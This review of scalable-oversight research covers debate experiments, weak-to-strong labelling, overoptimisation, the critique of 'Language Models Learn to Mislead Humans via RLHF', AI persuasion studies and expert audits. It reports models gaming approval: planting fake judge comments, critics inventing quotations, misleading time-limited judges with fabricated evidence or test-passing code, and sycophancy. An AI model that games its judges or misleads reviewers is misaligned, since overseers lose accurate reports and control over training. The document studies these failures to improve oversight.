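Irving and colleagues tested debate with a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal.

Most of the next experiments used QuALITY, the test on short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, then showed the arguments to judges who had not read the whole story. Neither one nor two turns of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

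In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results with longer debates between people who had read the story. Judges saw only the arguments and the passages that debaters quoted. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
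|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | people | 88% | 60% with neither story nor debate |
| Khan and colleagues | weaker models | 76% | 48% with neither story nor debate |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. This is encouraging because one might expect persuasive debaters to mislead judges more often.

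In these experiments, the judges could not see the text that contained the answer. Someone choosing between two answers about an unread story has little evidence, so even one relevant quotation helps, whether or not the judge can follow the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, and concludes that some of the gains came from finding evidence, not from checking answers better. By contrast, a non-expert judging a proof can usually see the whole proof and still can't tell whether it is correct.

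Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate with weaker models as judges on mathematics, programming and logic as well as reading. When judges could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer the question themselves. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

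Consultancy is easier for debate to beat, because experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and in those cases nobody argues for the right one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

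In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with non-experts and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus reactor had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a reaction.

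The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant followed these steps:

1. Choose between two general statements, such as whether humans have achieved controlled fusion on Earth. The researchers used the answers to divide people into those with a true general belief and those with a false one, and sometimes removed responses at random to balance the two groups.
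2. Choose between two specific statements about the topic and give a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or question a single copy that argued for one statement. Each AI system had three turns of up to 100 words.
4. Choose again and give a new confidence.

Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy did not help. Two other groups also read a debate and answered before discussing it, so those answers provide two more tests of the same procedure. The numbers of changed answers in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

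| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The gains in the last two groups were not statistically significant on their own. But across all three debate groups, 58 people corrected a mistake and 25 switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The average accuracy of all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so the gain in the debate-only group was probably larger than is typical.

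The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The debate-only group finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, with a standard error of about 7.6 points. The debate-only group also improved much more than the consultancy group, but it started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

Debate most helped people who started with a false general belief. In the debate-only group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after reading the debate, while accuracy among the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those who started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right.

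Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. A developer who relied on stated confidence would give these judgements too much weight. After debate, confidence was more informative. Among the judges Carro and colleagues used for this test, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for those who were at least 85% confident. That group gave 27.6% of the judgements, so keeping only their labels would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of the total.

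Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. A test of whether 58.4% was better than guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction, so the experiment provides no good evidence of transfer. The paper notes that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the debate-only group. But the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the similarity is weak evidence of transfer.

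The questions were unfamiliar, but they did not require difficult reasoning, and no subject experts checked the statements. Someone can learn whether a reactor worked from one sentence, but would need more than that to follow an argument about a subtle security hole.

### How much voting added

Carro and colleagues report their highest human accuracy for weighted voting. They calculated the votes from answers they had already collected, forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining the answers each person gave before any discussion. In the weighted version, each vote counted in proportion to the voter's stated confidence. If two people choose one statement with confidences of 40 and 35, and a third chooses the other with a confidence of 90, the third person's choice becomes the group's answer because 90 exceeds the combined 75.

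| | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 324 individuals available for groups | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both voting methods improved significantly after the debate (p = 0.028), which shows that debate helped the groups. A developer deciding whether to pay for three judges needs to know whether three do better than one, but Carro and colleagues report no test of this. The weighted vote was about seven points more accurate than the average individual, but with 72 groups the standard error of the vote's accuracy is nearly six points. The groups also included only 216 of the 324 people, and those 216 may not have been typical.

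The benefit of weighting is even less certain, because weighted voting was right in only two more groups than majority voting (47 versus 45). The size of the majority vote's gain is at least plausible, since Condorcet's formula predicts 62.8% accuracy for a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time.

### Letting the judges discuss

Discussion among judges might help if one notices a flaw that the others missed. In one experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

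In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two language models assigned to argue for opposite statements. The human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76. In both experiments, discussion made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models, which started with much better knowledge of the topics than the human judges had.

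| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The better models had little room to improve, so these results don't show how those models would judge a debate about something they didn't know.

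For two of the small models, much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Extra votes from the same model in the same order would not correct this bias.

To make the models' starting beliefs more like people's, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, because it rose slightly when the instructed belief was true and fell when it was false. The researchers told the models to keep the belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

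On these questions, people and models started with different knowledge, and the same arguments affected them differently, so a developer can't assume that a weaker model is a good substitute for people in a debate experiment.

### Using debate to label a stronger model's answers

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers. In their version, one model proposes an answer and a second instance of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend an assigned answer. The judge can see the whole problem. Consultancy is the same procedure without the critic.

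They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
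| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The stronger model solved more problems than the judge in all five pairs, but debate helped in only three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. These two conditions may explain when debate helps, but five pairs are too few to confirm it. A developer could test for both conditions on problems with known answers before using debate.

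Where debate worked, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake. The first objection gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The experiment tested the labels but did not train a model on them.

### Training a student on labels informed by debate

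Lang and colleagues did train a student. They combined debate with the weak-to-strong method that Burns and colleagues had used:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B, the stronger model, debate whether an answer is correct for three turns.
2. Four copies of Qwen-7B, the weaker model, learn from correctly labelled examples to judge answers with the help of debate transcripts. Each copy sees a different debate about the same answer.
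3. The four weak models judge new examples, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. Another copy of Qwen-14B trains on those averages.

The table shows the student's accuracy for different sources of labels.

| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model, no debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Consultancy | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
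| One weak model with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four weak models, same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Four weak models, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Ground truth | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

Lang and colleagues report large improvements in the performance gap recovered (PGR), for example from 44% to 76% on science questions (SciQ). That gain is only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, because the weak model alone was already 90.0% accurate. On AnthropicHH, which tests human preferences, the full method reached a PGR of 70%, but even the student trained on ground truth barely beat chance.

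Debate with a single weak model added at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain appeared when the four weak models read different debates, perhaps because this made their mistakes less alike. But Lang and colleagues did not report results for four weak models without debates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from debate and how much from combining four models. The weak models had also learned the task from correct labels, which would be scarce in practice.

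### Training the debaters to win

Training tests a judge more severely than a fixed set of arguments does, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces human judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic makes reward hacking harder. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

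1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, writes a short argument against it.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

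All eight votes come from the same judge, so they share its consistent mistakes. The researchers knew the correct answers and used them only to measure accuracy.

Without the critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward continued to rise. Its solutions increasingly included fake comments from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for the rest of training. Training directly on correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

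Kenton and colleagues describe the two-point improvement as recovering 45% of the gap, but they measure from the model trained without a critic, whereas PGR is usually measured from the supervisor's accuracy. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so the usual PGR would be about 56% without the critic and 76% with it. The more important result may be that accuracy stayed high with the critic. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop a training run that has no critic.

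The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of 50 to 150 words kept the debate balanced but prevented the critic from explaining a subtle mistake at length. The researchers had instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training those critics rarely did so, because they earned more reward by objecting.

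Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped the judge and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. The extra round helped here but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because training had produced a critic whose objections needed answering.

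Another experiment shows why a good critic may not be enough. When the researchers trained the critic on correct labels, it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. When the judge compared two solutions without a critic, the model learned to exploit the comparisons even faster than single judgements.

Each of these problems had one checkable final answer, so the experiment does not show whether debate would keep training reliable for research proposals, where a persuasive argument is harder to distinguish from a sound one.

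### Systematic judge errors and juries

In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones and argue over one of them until the judge can settle it. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) object in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that if a judge consistently misjudges certain claims, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate to end on one of them, even if the honest debater has the better argument overall.

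Suppose a judge is right about 95% of small claims and always gets the same 5% wrong. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate to any of 20 unrelated claims has a 64% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the judge would do against an opponent who looks for mistakes.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury may reduce the risk that a debater finds a claim the judges get wrong. If three judges each misjudge 5% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about only 0.7% of claims. A debater with 20 claims to choose from then has about a 14% chance of finding one that the majority misjudges. If all three judges misjudge the same claims, the chance is 64%, the same as with a single judge.

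Carro and colleagues provide a partial test. They formed 36 human groups in which most members had a true general belief and 36 in which most had a false one. The table compares these groups' majority votes with the judgements of individuals from the same three experiments.

| | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a true general belief | 65% | 70% |
| One person with a false general belief | 28% | 44% |
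| Group of three, most with a true belief | 67% | 83% |
| Group of three, most with a false belief | 19% | 42% |

Debate helped groups whether most members started with a true belief or a false one, but voting seems to have added accuracy only when most started with a true one. Groups where most members started with a false belief did about as well as a single person with the same false belief, and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy only from 42% to 44%. The figures are imprecise because there were only 36 groups of each kind, but the pattern is what shared errors among members would produce.

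The same problem was worse in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. After the debate, the majority vote was right 95% of the time when the researchers had given two of the three a true belief, but only 12% of the time when they had given two a false one. Panels of seven did not do significantly better overall. Making the copies discuss until they agreed reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

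Discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. Carro and colleagues made panels diverse by using several different models and giving them different demographic descriptions. After the debate, discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the diverse panels' accuracy had been 61.3% before the debate, so debate and discussion together added only three percentage points.

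In panels of seven identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion among identical models therefore gave the truth no advantage, but the argument for debate relies on the truth having one when two debaters face a judge. The researchers changed the models and their descriptions together, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

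These results support part of the jury proposal, since diversity mattered more than the number of judges. They don't test the part about a dishonest debater. Carro and colleagues assigned the statements in advance, so no debater could search for a claim that most of the jury would misjudge. They also didn't test voting by diverse panels of models, and they balanced their human groups by belief but didn't otherwise select them for diversity. A stronger test would be to train debaters against a jury and compare its verdicts with the truth as training continued, as Kenton and colleagues did for a single judge.

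## When models are trained to win non-expert approval

Researchers tested most of the methods in earlier sections on outputs that didn't depend on the judges' decisions. A model trained to win the judges' approval produces more of whatever they approve, including mistakes they can't see, so judges who were accurate before training can become inaccurate even if they judge the same way as before.

### Repeated selection by approval

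Suppose a model produces three kinds of output, and a non-expert judge approves each kind at a fixed rate.

| Kind of output | Share before training | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% |
| Convincing error | 5% | 90% |
| Plain error | 45% | 20% |

Convincing errors get slightly more approval than correct answers, perhaps because they leave out the caveats that a correct answer needs. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. After *k* rounds, each share is proportional to

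starting share · (approval rate)^k

| Rounds | Correct | Convincing errors | Plain errors | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 54% |
| 2 | 85% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% | 1% | 81% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | almost 0% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% | almost 0% | 85% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% | almost 0% | 89% |

The first rounds of training mostly remove obvious errors, which makes the model much better. After that, the model can gain approval only by replacing correct answers with convincing errors. Accuracy peaks after the third round, but approval keeps rising, so a developer who sees only approval has no reason to stop there.

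Testing the judge beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Its verdicts are right 77% of the time on the original outputs but 44% of the time on the outputs after twenty rounds.

If a majority vote of eleven judges with independent errors replaces the judge, the panel approves 98.8% of correct answers, 1.2% of plain errors and 99.97% of convincing errors. After two rounds, 91% of outputs are correct, 9% are convincing errors and almost none are plain errors. After twenty rounds, 89% are correct and 11% are convincing errors. The panel slows the decline because it approves nearly everything that isn't plainly wrong, but the share of convincing errors still more than doubles from its original 5%.

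This benefit depends on rewarding the majority verdict. If the reward is instead the share of the eleven judges who approve, the average rewards for the three kinds are again 80%, 90% and 20%. After twenty rounds, 49% of outputs are correct, the same as with one judge.

RLHF doesn't usually work in discrete rounds, but the mathematics is similar. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the model that best balances reward and penalty produces each output with a probability proportional to

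original probability · e^(reward/β)

When the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, a penalty of β = 1/20 gives the same shares as twenty rounds in the table. A stronger penalty is equivalent to fewer rounds. Real training can also be worse than the example, because a real model can learn to make convincing errors that it never made before.

### Errors in the reward model and errors in the judges

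When a reward model is used in place of the judges, it may mispredict what they would say, and the judges themselves may be wrong about the output. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists both as obstacles.

Most research on *overoptimisation*, in which the reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving, concerns the first problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a common way to study overoptimisation, introduced by Gao and colleagues. Researchers replace the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and train a smaller reward model on its preferences. They then train a language model against the smaller reward model and track the gold score. Larger reward models, more preference data and combining several reward models all reduce overoptimisation.

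Developers can also collect new labels on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeating this reduced overoptimisation, although the benefit levelled off after three rounds. But these simulations treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they can't show what happens when the judges are wrong. In the three-kinds example, every round already uses the judge's exact approval rates on the current outputs, and accuracy still falls to 49%.

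Standard tests can miss damage to the reward model too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted a growing share of preference labels. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the reward signal but hardly changed the reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers. In a separate experiment, Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Asking judges to confirm their votes may therefore be a weak check.

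### An experiment with time-limited judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval misleads real people. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, based on the QuALITY stories, a model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the story but had only three minutes.
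- In the programming task, based on a set of problems called APPS, a model wrote a program. The judges were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed each problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

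The judges then assessed outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (false-positive rate) | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

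True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences between them reflect how convincing its mistakes were. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

The judges put at least as much effort into checking the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first. One of these programs passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but tended to fail the judge's first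 test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less.

When Wen and colleagues trained other models with the true answers as the reward, those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### Missing text in the reading task

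*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the ICLR machine-learning conference, reports serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the training could only teach the model to sound persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

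They then repeated the general-reward experiment with the full stories and a newer model (Llama 3.1) that was allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it went from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the missing text and also on either the older model or the lack of reasoning.

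Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would mislead people. The programming result has similar but milder flaws. The program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the post on the forum LessWrong, says its authors would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

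In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs short is common in popular training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is somewhat persuasive for hard-to-label tasks, where judges often can't see what makes an answer right, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained. A developer who uses non-expert judges usually hopes that the model knows more than the judges do. The missing experiment would give the model all the information it needs to answer correctly, reward it according to judges who can't check the answer, and test whether it becomes more accurate or only more convincing.

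Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on a test about marketplace products it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which models agreed with users more after RLHF, possibly because judges had preferred agreeable answers. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model trained against an AI judge without a critic became less accurate while its reward kept rising.

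### How persuasive current models are

Wen and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after a conversation. The models moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders:

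| Human persuaders | AI's lead on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. In people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

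Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and donations. Participants did not have to label outputs as right or wrong, and whether to support a policy often has no correct answer. The results therefore don't show how often a leading model could persuade a panel of judges to accept a false answer.

They do suggest how it might happen. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If judges of AI outputs react the same way, a model could win approval by adding more claims. Voting would not correct this, because most judges would share the same weakness.

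Limiting the AI's message length and writing speed to human levels cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and removed its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Developers could try similar limits on what judges read. A limit makes a model less persuasive but doesn't make its claims more accurate, and it may leave too little space to explain a difficult answer.

### Using judgements to repair the training examples

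Instead of training a model to win approval, a developer can use the same judgements to improve the examples it learns from. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, start with a set of questions and unreliable written answers. Each round of iterative label refinement (ILR) has five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the model on each.
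2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the judges to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Where they prefer the new answer, put it in place of the old one. Replace at most 15% of the examples per round, starting with the choices the judges are most confident about.
5. Fine-tune the original model from scratch on the updated examples.

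Ye and colleagues compared ILR with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of RLHF that trains the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In most of their tests, smaller language models supplied both the flawed answers and the comparisons in place of people. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. ILR beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. DPO gave little or no improvement over imitating the flawed answers, and sometimes made the model worse.

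They traced DPO's failure to the penalty β. A weak penalty worked best with perfect comparisons because it let the model move far from its flawed starting point, but it led to overoptimisation when the comparisons were unreliable. A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also stopped the model from unlearning its original mistakes. ILR avoids this trade-off because it retrains the model from scratch each time. The judges' choices still mattered, since replacing examples without asking the judges reduced performance.

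Ye and colleagues then tested both methods with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. ILR improved faster than DPO over two rounds. One worker had described a "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and a judge replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. The results resembled those of the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people compared these everyday answers fairly well. The human study therefore tests ILR with poor written answers more than with unreliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues didn't compare ILR with RLHF that uses a separate reward model.

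ILR slows down selection by the judges but doesn't make their judgements more accurate. Suppose each judge prefers a certain convincing error to the correct answer 60% of the time. If the model proposes that error as a replacement for a correct example, a majority of eleven such judges, whose errors are otherwise independent, will accept it about 75% of the time, so the panel does more harm than a single judge would. ILR can still raise overall accuracy for several rounds, as long as the judges accept more good replacements than bad ones.

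### Expert audits of approved outputs

Experts can check a sample of outputs during training without labelling the training data. In the three-kinds example with a single judge, an expert who checked 100 random outputs would find about 14 errors after the third round, 25 after the tenth and 51 after the twentieth. The audit at round ten would find more errors than the audit at round three about 97% of the time, even though approval had risen. The developer could then go back to the earlier version. If the experts missed half of the convincing errors, they would find about 7, 12 and 26. They would underestimate the error rate but still see it rise.

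The outputs with the highest approval deserve extra attention. When the panel of eleven judges the original outputs, about 10% of those approved by a majority are wrong, compared with 27% of those approved by all eleven. This is because a convincing error is more likely than a correct answer to win unanimous approval. Auditing unanimously approved outputs finds almost three times as many mistakes per expert label as auditing all majority-approved outputs, though only a random sample shows the overall error rate.

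Experts also miss flaws. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that found flaws in ChatGPT training data reviewers had rated "flawless". Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as their judges. AISI points out that auditors find it hard to stay attentive when almost all the work they see is good, and that they may not know the code they are reviewing. Small audits also miss rare failures. If one in 1,000 approved outputs has a serious flaw, an expert who checks 100 of them and catches every flaw in those still has about a 90% chance of finding none.

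An audit also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, because this selects for errors the auditors miss. AISI raises a similar concern about coding tasks, where fixing each kind of reward hacking that developers discover probably leaves the kinds that are harder to detect. Audits by a separate group of experts whose findings don't influence training would reduce this risk.

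### When experts can't settle the question either

Audits require someone who can recognise the right answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at AISI argue that for some research, nobody can do this reliably. They discuss *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a picture, even though it is difficult to define what makes a picture show one.

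Their example is research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of this research. The argument assumes that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The research has to produce an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own.
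2. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. They must judge how relevant each result is and how the results combine.
3. People make systematic mistakes in these judgements, so agents trained on human approval will make mistakes that reviewers don't notice.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe caused by a system that everyone believed was safe.
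5. Human approval is therefore not enough to train agents for this work.

A version of the correlated-judges problem arises in the second step. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 5%.

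Some of these premises are matters of logic, while others need evidence.

| Premise | Type | Support that Bowkis and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| People systematically misjudge some alignment research | empirical | past scientific errors, unreliable findings in psychology |
| Training for approval favours errors that reviewers miss | follows from selection, but its size is empirical | general argument |
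| AI agents make unfamiliar errors and share more of them than people do | empirical | shared training data and model weights, examples of odd mistakes |
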